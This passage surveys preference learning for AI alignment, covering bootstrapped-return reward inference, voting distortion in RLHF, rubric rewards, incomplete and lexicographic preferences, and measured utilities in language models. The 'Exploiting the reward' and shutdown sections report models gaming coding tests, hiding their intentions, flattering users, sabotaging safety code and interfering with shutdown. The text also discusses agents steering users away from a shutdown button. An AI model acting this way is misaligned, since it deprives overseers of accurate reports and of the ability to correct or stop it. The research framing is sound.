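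A small error of this kind can ruin a policy. In an example adapted from Van Roy's, a mail robot waits in the office, where a letter arrives with a 1% chance at each step. It then spends one step in the mailroom, for a reward of −1, and earns 20 for delivering the letter at the next step. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward for the mailroom is +1 instead of −1, because people like to see the robot there. Under the learned reward, a round earns about 0.21 per step, while staying in the mailroom earns 1 per step. The robot therefore stays in the mailroom, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

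### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy's solution is to learn rewards and expectations together. They assume that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which adds the value V that they expect from the final state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

V represents what the person believes will happen, so it can be wrong. In one example, a robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and a clip shows it moving away from the treasure to the left edge. A person prefers that clip because they believe a robot that leaves on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure. A program that assumes the person judges by regret and shares the program's model of the grid would infer a large reward at the left edge. A program that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the preference to a high V at the left edge and still infer that the reward is at the treasure.

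Comparing clips that end in the same state helps to separate the rewards from V, the value of the final state. V is the same for both clips and cancels, so only the rewards affect the choice.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms. The person's preferences over lotteries of endless histories must come from some reward function. The person must also imagine some future after each clip, and prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the complete history it leads to. The imagined future may be wrong, but the starting state must have no lasting effect on how often each state occurs in it. If r and V fit the person's preferences over clips, then r also represents their preferences over endless histories.

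They also work out when each assumption leads to the right reward with unlimited data, if the program knows how the environment works:

| How people judge | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Right | Can be wrong | Right |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Right | Right | Right |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
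| Bootstrapped return | Can be wrong | Can be wrong | Right |

Bootstrapped return is therefore the safest assumption of the three, but learning rewards under it takes a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach a corner of a 25-square grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls. The program recovered the same goal from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 300 for each of the 50 unknown numbers, to bring the typical error in the rewards down to a tenth of their range. Regan and Boutilier's program needed fewer than two per reward, but it stopped as soon as the best policy was clear. Marklund and Van Roy's simulated people followed the bootstrapped model exactly, so the test doesn't show whether real people do.

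*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to make people's choices fit the preference model used to learn the reward. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret worked well, but it requires knowing the reward function in advance. Training people to judge by one of these measures also worked well in the original task, but in a new task it showed no benefit for one of the two models, possibly because the session was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings. These results suggest that designers should choose the question and the model together, since the fitted reward depends partly on how the question is asked.

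According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the differences between these models mostly disappear in ordinary language-model training, where people compare complete answers to the same prompt and so don't have to imagine how an unfinished task would continue. The differences matter again when people judge part of a long conversation or a partly completed piece of work.

### One reward for many people

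RLHF also combines the answers of many people, who may want different things. Suppose that for 51 of 100 people, response A has a utility of 0.51 and response B has 0.49, while for the other 49, A has 0 and B has 1. If everyone always picks the response with higher utility for them, A wins by 51 to 49 and the reward model ranks it first, even though A's average utility is 0.26 and B's is 0.74.

Boutilier had studied this problem in voting before it became a concern in training language models. In *Optimal social choice functions* (2015), Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues treat a ranking as a partial description of a voter's utilities and look for the voting rule that gives the highest total utility. They use a measure called distortion, which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein had introduced. Distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to that of the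 option the rule picks, over all utilities that fit the rankings.

Suppose half the voters rank A first among ten options, the other half rank B first, and a voting rule picks A. A's supporters might value all ten options at 0.1, while B's supporters value B at 1 and everything else at 0. B then averages 0.55 and A averages 0.05, a ratio of 11. Tossing a coin between A and B averages 0.30, which reduces the ratio to 1.8. With m options, every rule, even a randomized one, has a distortion (worst-case ratio) of at least √m/3 on some sets of rankings.

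These figures assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1, because otherwise one voter could count for arbitrarily more than another. Boutilier and colleagues think comparing utilities between people is reasonable in many practical settings, such as recommending products to a group, but not in every election.

Voting rules do much better on average than in the worst case. If each voter's utility for each option is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the best rule on average is the Borda count. With three options, it gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. It is best because a voter's first, second and third choices have average utilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which are evenly spaced like the points.

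### How mistakes reveal strength of preference

People's mistakes can make the combined choices more informative. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities between 0 and 1, and chooses A over B with probability σ(β[u(A) − u(B)]). A higher β means fewer mistakes. For the 100 people above, the formula gives:

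| β | Share of choices for A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 200 | 50.1% |
| No mistakes | 51% |

When people make mistakes, the majority split fairly evenly because they barely care which option wins. The minority care a great deal and choose B more consistently, so B wins until β reaches about 196.

This depends on everyone having the same β. If two people have identical utilities but one reads more carefully, that person's choices are more consistent. The program then treats that person's preferences as stronger, because care in answering and strength of preference have the same effect on the data.

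Even with a common β, some information is lost because the logistic curve flattens out. A preference ten times as strong moves the probability of a choice less than ten times as far from one half. Suppose β = 5 and 20% of people value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and all other responses at 0.1. Almost exactly half of all choices then favour A over any given rival, and the rivals also tie with each other. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can identify A as the best response on average from the data, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of each rival is 0.08.

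Gölz and colleagues use examples like this to prove that, with one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. Distortion is measured here against the best policy that someone who knew everyone's utilities could choose.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it does so without fitting a reward. The permitted policy with the highest average utility therefore can't beat the chosen policy more than half the time. The proof then bounds the logistic curve with straight lines, which converts this limit on wins into a limit on how much higher the rival's average utility can be.

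RLHF does worse because it fits one reward function to everyone, in effect the utilities of a "mythical" average user. If nothing keeps the language model close to its original version, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score, the one that wins the largest share of comparisons. Its worst-case distortion is then at least about β when β is large, twice what no method can avoid.

The penalty for leaving the original model can make this much worse. Suppose most people love response C, mildly like A and get no value from B, while a tiny minority love only B. Suppose also that nearly all comparisons include C. A and B both lose to C almost every time, so the majority's slight preference for A over B hardly affects A's score, and the minority's preference for B can give B a higher score than A. If the original model almost never produces C, the penalty keeps the trained model from producing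 it often, and training favors B over A. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can grow exponentially with β in such cases.

These are worst cases, and actual losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They wanted a policy that works well for each of several overlapping groups, such as coffee experts or people who work from home. Their method gives different responses to people in different groups, and its worst-case limit for each group is the same as that of Nash learning for the whole population.

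The worst-off group was the one with the largest gap between its best fixed mix of coffees and what it received. Its average distortion was 1.08 with Brodkey and colleagues' method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 when the four coffees were served at random. So Nash learning, which optimises for the whole population, left this group worse off than no learning at all. Brodkey and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they chose the groups by judgement after seeing some of the data. The simulated people also made no mistakes, and the theory gives no guarantee for that case.

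### Rubrics as additive utilities

Since 2025, developers have also trained language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. In HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published that year, 262 physicians helped write criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

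Anisha Gunjal and colleagues turned such lists into rewards for training in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). One version of their reward is

$$r(y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j(y)$ is 1 if response y meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. This is an additive utility function with yes-or-no attributes. It is therefore correct only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each criterion the same chance of being met.

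Many natural criteria fail that test. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to naming the right drug and giving the right dose:

| Response | Rubric score | Physician's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right drug, right dose | 1 | 1 |
| Right drug, wrong dose | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Wrong drug, right dose | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 0 |

A model that gets both right half the time and both wrong otherwise has an average score of 0.5. So does a model that always gets exactly one right, alternating between the two. The physician's average utility is 0.5 for the first model and 0.05 for the second, but training on this rubric does not favor the first.

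Criteria can also be substitutes. If either of two painkillers would do, an answer that recommends both shouldn't get twice the points. If one criterion is accuracy and another is the absence of false statements, an answer loses points twice for a single mistake. The condition is more plausible for unrelated criteria, such as a polite tone and the use of metric units.

Penalties have a similar problem. If a response earns all 30 available points but loses 10 for dangerous advice, it still scores 0.67. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Zenan Huang and colleagues let failure on a critical criterion cancel the rest of the reward, and they also allow interactions between pairs of criteria. In the drug example, a designer could replace the two criteria with one table of four entries, as in a generalized additive model. In their other approach, Gunjal and colleagues showed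 a language model the whole rubric and asked for one overall score. That score can reflect interactions, but it doesn't show how the model traded one criterion against another.

A criterion's weight should be the difference it makes to the value of a whole response, which is why Boutilier elicits weights by asking people to compare complete cars. An expert who only rates the importance of "gives the right dose" may have no particular pair of responses in mind. Dividing by the maximum score also gives every prompt the same range, so a perfect answer about a mild cold counts as much as one about a heart attack.

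### Exploiting the reward

A reward that is accurate on ordinary responses can still fail once a system has learned to exploit its errors, as developers have reported in several cases. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned during training to pass coding tests by ending the program early or skipping the tests. When they penalised the model for writing about such tricks in its reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and often continued to cheat. In May 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-4o had made the chatbot excessively flattering, and that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. OpenAI had begun to withdraw the update within days of its release. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model trained on coding tasks it could cheat on also behaved badly in other situations, and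 tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of test runs. Anthropic had first given the model documents describing the tricks, so the experiment is better evidence of what cheating can lead to than of how often models discover it unaided.

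## Preferences that no single utility function captures

People can't always rank their options, and they sometimes put one concern so far above another that no finite penalty expresses the difference. Almost every method so far assumes instead that each person has one utility function and that the difficulty is finding it. Fitting a reward model to perfect answers wouldn't remove this limitation, because the model would still be a single function.

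### Options that a person can't rank

The orderability axiom, usually called completeness in decision theory, requires that a person either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between careers in the military and the priesthood who prefers neither. This person isn't indifferent, because they would stay undecided even if the military offered a slightly higher salary, which would lead an indifferent person to choose it.

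The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a utility function can still agree with all the preferences such a person does have. But any one function also ranks the pairs that the person leaves unranked. To represent the gaps, decision theorists use a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions and count only unanimous rankings:

$$A \succ B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad EU_u(A) > EU_u(B)\ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}$$

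Suppose the set contains two functions:

| Career | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 8 | 3 |
| Military with a higher salary | 9 | 4 |
| Priesthood | 3 | 8 |
| Teaching | 5 | 5 |

Both utility functions give the higher salary more utility, so the person prefers it. The functions rank the military and the priesthood in opposite orders, with or without the raise, so those two careers are left unranked. A CP-net also leaves some pairs unranked, but unlike a set of utility functions, it can't be used to compare lotteries.

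A program with such a set of utility functions can exclude some options but may still be left with several. Aumann's rule, maximality, excludes an option only if every function ranks the same alternative above it. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits only options that are best under at least one function. If one function ranks A above B above C and another ranks them in the opposite order, maximality permits all three and E-admissibility excludes B. Minimax regret can select an option like B, as it did with option 4 in the Toronto table.

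A coin toss between the military (without the raise) and the priesthood has an expected utility of 5.5 under both functions, so the person prefers it to teaching, even though they prefer neither of those careers to teaching. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes that a person should prefer one lottery to another only if some prize in the first is better than some prize in the second, which rules out this preference. It also contains a proof that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom when incomplete preferences cover a rich enough range of options. Under that axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes their order. Someone who gives up completeness may therefore have reason to question independence too.

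### Unknown preferences and unsettled ones

This set has the same mathematical form as the feasible set in Boutilier's methods. But one function in a feasible set is the person's own, and each answer helps to find it by eliminating others. If the person has no settled preference, none of the functions is the true one.

Suppose a user prefers juice for certain to a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of tea. They would prefer the gamble if the chance of coffee were 90%, and they have no view about the chances in between. If the program requires a yes or no to a bound query at 80%, the user has to pick one. A yes raises the lower bound on juice to 0.8. The user may then stick to that answer, in which case the question has created the preference it was meant to measure, or they may say no the next day, which leaves almost nothing in the program's feasible set.

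If the set of utility functions represents ignorance about the user's preferences, the program can give each function a probability and average them. But if the user's values are unsettled, equal weights are a trade-off the programmer has chosen for the user.

The two cases are hard to tell apart because a person who has a preference but is unsure of it may also stay undecided after a small raise. Some philosophers hold that there is always a fact about which option is better, even when people can't discover it. On that view, every apparent gap in a person's preferences would be ignorance. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) traces a related problem to Savage, who discussed the difficulty of distinguishing indifference from incompleteness.

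Some evidence suggests that people construct their answers on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system are. In three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, people rated the two versions differently. Three pairs are too few to show how common this is, but a reward model fitted to such ratings would partly learn the effects of the wording.

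### Absolute priorities

Suppose a designer doesn't want the coffee robot to risk injuring anyone to fetch a drink. An ordinary utility function can only attach a large penalty to injury. With a penalty of 1,000 and a 0.0005 probability of injury per errand, the expected loss is 0.5, so the robot would take the risk for a coffee worth 1. A penalty of 10,000 would stop this errand, but the robot would still accept any risk below 0.0001. The risks also accumulate, and over 1,000 errands at 0.0005 each, the chance of at least one injury is 39%.

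A lexicographic utility function removes the trade-off. It gives each outcome a list of numbers in order of priority, and the agent compares the second numbers only if the first are equal, as a dictionary does with the letters of words. If injury comes first and coffee second, no amount of coffee makes up for any increase in the risk of injury.

This breaks the continuity axiom. Doing nothing ranks below a safe coffee and above an injury, so continuity requires a probability p at which the user is indifferent between doing nothing and a gamble that yields coffee with probability p and an injury otherwise. If p is below 1, the gamble risks injury, so the user prefers doing nothing. If p is 1, the coffee is certain, so the user prefers the gamble, and no value of p makes the two options equal. Decision theorists call such preferences non-Archimedean, because no number of smaller goods adds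 up to the greater one.

Absolute priorities are appealing because some rules are supposed to hold whatever the benefits of breaking them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that many ethical theories contain such priorities. But they also describe the main problem, which is that a robot whose top priority is "do not kill" may refuse to take the car to fetch coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone.

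Uncertainty makes this problem widespread. If one route has an injury risk of 0.00050 and another has 0.00049, the robot must choose the second even if it is an hour slower. Two actions rarely have exactly the same risk, so the top priority determines nearly every decision and the user's other preferences hardly count. One remedy in the philosophical literature is to treat very small probabilities as zero. But with a cut-off of 0.001, the robot would ignore the risk on each of its 1,000 errands and again reach a 39% chance of an injury.

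### Forced choices and shutdown instructions

Benavoli and colleagues use both ideas in a model of an assistant. A person sends a robot a set of choices they have made between options, and the robot infers a probability distribution over the person's utilities. It then finds an option that might improve on the person's current plan. As in the off-switch game, it can act, do nothing or defer to the person. In 1,000 simulations with 30 error-prone choices each, a robot that kept only the best-fitting utility function never deferred. It had no uncertainty about the person's utilities, so it had nothing to gain by deferring to someone who makes mistakes.

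They then ask what happens when a person with two utility functions has to choose between options they can't compare. They assume that the person combines the functions with a weight that averages t but varies a little from one choice to the next. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the advantages of x over y under the two functions. The probability that the person picks x is then approximately

$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t\Delta_1+(1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right)$$

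where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and τ measures how much the weight varies.

In the career example, let t be 0.6 and τ be 0.1. The military without the raise then has an average advantage of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 over the priesthood, and the person chooses it 84% of the time. The raise also has an average advantage of 1, but the person always takes it because it increases utility under both functions. A robot that assumes a single utility function would interpret the 16% of choices for the priesthood as mistakes, although they are not, and would stop deferring to the person if it had no uncertainty.

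The remedy is to let people answer that they can't choose, and to learn several utilities from those answers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, if the person is rational, no other action then dominates deferring in their model. This is weaker than proving that deferring is best, because an action can be undominated when it is merely incomparable with the others. The proof also doesn't show that safety requires incomplete preferences, since a robot in the same model that assumes one utility function may still defer if it is uncertain enough.

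Benavoli and colleagues' argument for lexicographic utilities concerns shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down before finishing. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to complete the tasks. Benavoli and colleagues want a robot that shuts down when told to, doesn't shut itself down otherwise, and has preferences about its tasks that are independent of the shutdown instruction. Independence makes the utility function the sum of a term for shutdown and a term for the tasks. They prove that such a function can meet the other two requirements only if the shutdown term depends on the instruction, so that the robot in effect gets extra utility for obeying.

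A finite bonus for obeying a shutdown command fails when shutdown would prevent enough work. If obeying is worth 10 and each completed task is worth 4, the robot obeys when shutdown would prevent two tasks but not when it would prevent three. An infinite bonus leaves the robot unable to tell a good way of doing a task from a bad one, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2. A lexicographic function that puts obedience first and the tasks second avoids both problems.

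Obedience is a better candidate for an absolute priority than "do not kill", because the instruction is clear and, in the model, the robot can follow it with certainty. A real robot might be unsure whether it had heard an instruction, which would bring back the problem of tiny probabilities. The model also takes the instruction as given. A robot that is working well has a reason to keep the person from wanting to press the button, and nothing in its utility function prevents it from doing so. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out time, and that an agent might give up some utility now to control the button later. They also assume utilitarianism, expected utility maximisation and Bayesian reasoning, and leave the implementation of lexicographic utilities to future work.

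### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the whole approach. They argue that a preference shows which option a person ranks higher but not why, and that an assistant needs the reasons in a new situation. Someone may prefer one film because it is funny and another because it is beautiful. They therefore model a decision in three steps: the person evaluates the options by each of their values, weighs the values against each other as far as they can, and then decides. A utility function describes only the result, and using one assumes that the weighing always succeeds.

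They also deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. The standard defence of completeness is a money pump, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson developed in 2022. Suppose the person above has a military job offer at the higher salary. They may trade it for a place in the priesthood, since they prefer neither, and then trade that for a military job at the lower salary for the same reason. They end up with a worse offer than they started with, although they never chose an option they liked less than the one they gave up.

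Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that the person can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up the higher salary, they refuse the lower one and stay in the priesthood. A defender of utility theory can answer that the person now behaves as if they ranked the priesthood above both military jobs, so a single utility function describes their choices. That is true of this sequence of offers, but a different sequence could have left the same person in the military, and no single function with strict rankings would have predicted both results.

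Another defence is practical. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no way to decide between two actions. It could pick any option that isn't worse than any other, but an assistant that serves millions of people and always breaks ties the same way would have a large effect on matters those people haven't made up their minds about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share this worry, but see it as a reason to represent the gaps in people's preferences faithfully. They also concede that utility functions are useful because they are more compact than a long list of comparisons.

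Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using utility functions within a single task but not to compare tasks. Suppose an assistant earns up to 1 for an easy request and 0.6 for a hard one. If it maximises the total, it gains by persuading its user to make easy requests, even though its reward for each request is correct. Following Thornley, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the assistant should rank two histories only if the user gives the same instructions at the same times in both. It then has no preference about which instructions it receives, including an instruction to shut down. This addresses the gap in the lexicographic model, but they admit that it is unclear how to build such preferences into large systems. They also accept that agents with a single utility function might be safe if they remain uncertain about it.

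"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Such standards can rule out actions that a user's preferences would permit. But they can also conflict, as when honesty is unhelpful, and an assistant still needs some way to weigh uncertain outcomes.

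### Utility functions measured in language models

The same theory can describe an AI system's choices as well as its user's. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only A or B. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers used an algorithm to choose the most informative ones, and they presented each chosen pair in both orders.

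Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as normally distributed. If d is the mean utility of x minus that of y, and s² is the sum of their two variances, the probability of choosing x is

$$\Pr(\text{choose } x)=\Phi(d/s)$$

If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, the language model should choose x 84% of the time. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the unit of utility comes from how consistently the respondent chooses.

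The fit improved with model size. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, the probability that a triple formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have coherent value systems that emerge with scale. They report that some models value themselves above humans. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new scenarios.

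The low rate of cycles is good evidence of a consistent ranking, but the forced choice can't show whether that ranking is complete. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time when each pair is shown in both orders. The fitted utilities then make it look indifferent, and a model with no preference to report would look the same.

Mazeika and colleagues found that their results held up when they translated the questions into seven languages, rephrased them or added unrelated text. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports similar stability for dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Across 262 prompts and four models, paraphrasing had no statistically reliable effect on how often the models put the living subject first.

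Other changes in wording do matter. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compares fifty ways of asking which of two names, cities or numbers a model prefers. When asked which it would "put first", the model overwhelmingly chose the one that came first in alphabetical or numerical order. It had apparently answered a question about sorting, so the wording had changed what the experiment measured.

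*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) varied the task during which models were asked to choose. Five models made over 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but rankings within a category varied substantially. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of 10 to 1 in one context could therefore be about 25 to 1 or 4 to 1 in another. In a separate test with 15 countries, the models ranked countries from the Global South higher when writing a video script than with no context.

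This weakens the claim that each model has one utility function, but not the claim that its choices have structure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with questions about jokes and moral dilemmas. One could represent a model by a set of utility functions, one for each context, and accept only the rankings on which they all agree. For the models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, this would preserve much of the order between categories but turn the exchange rates into wide ranges.

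Even a stable ranking may have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment that measured each model's utilities and then attached a high-utility or low-utility consequence to a piece of work. Judges who didn't know which consequence was at stake found the work no better when the model had ranked that consequence higher. Other cues in the prompt did change the quality of the work, so the test could detect an effect.
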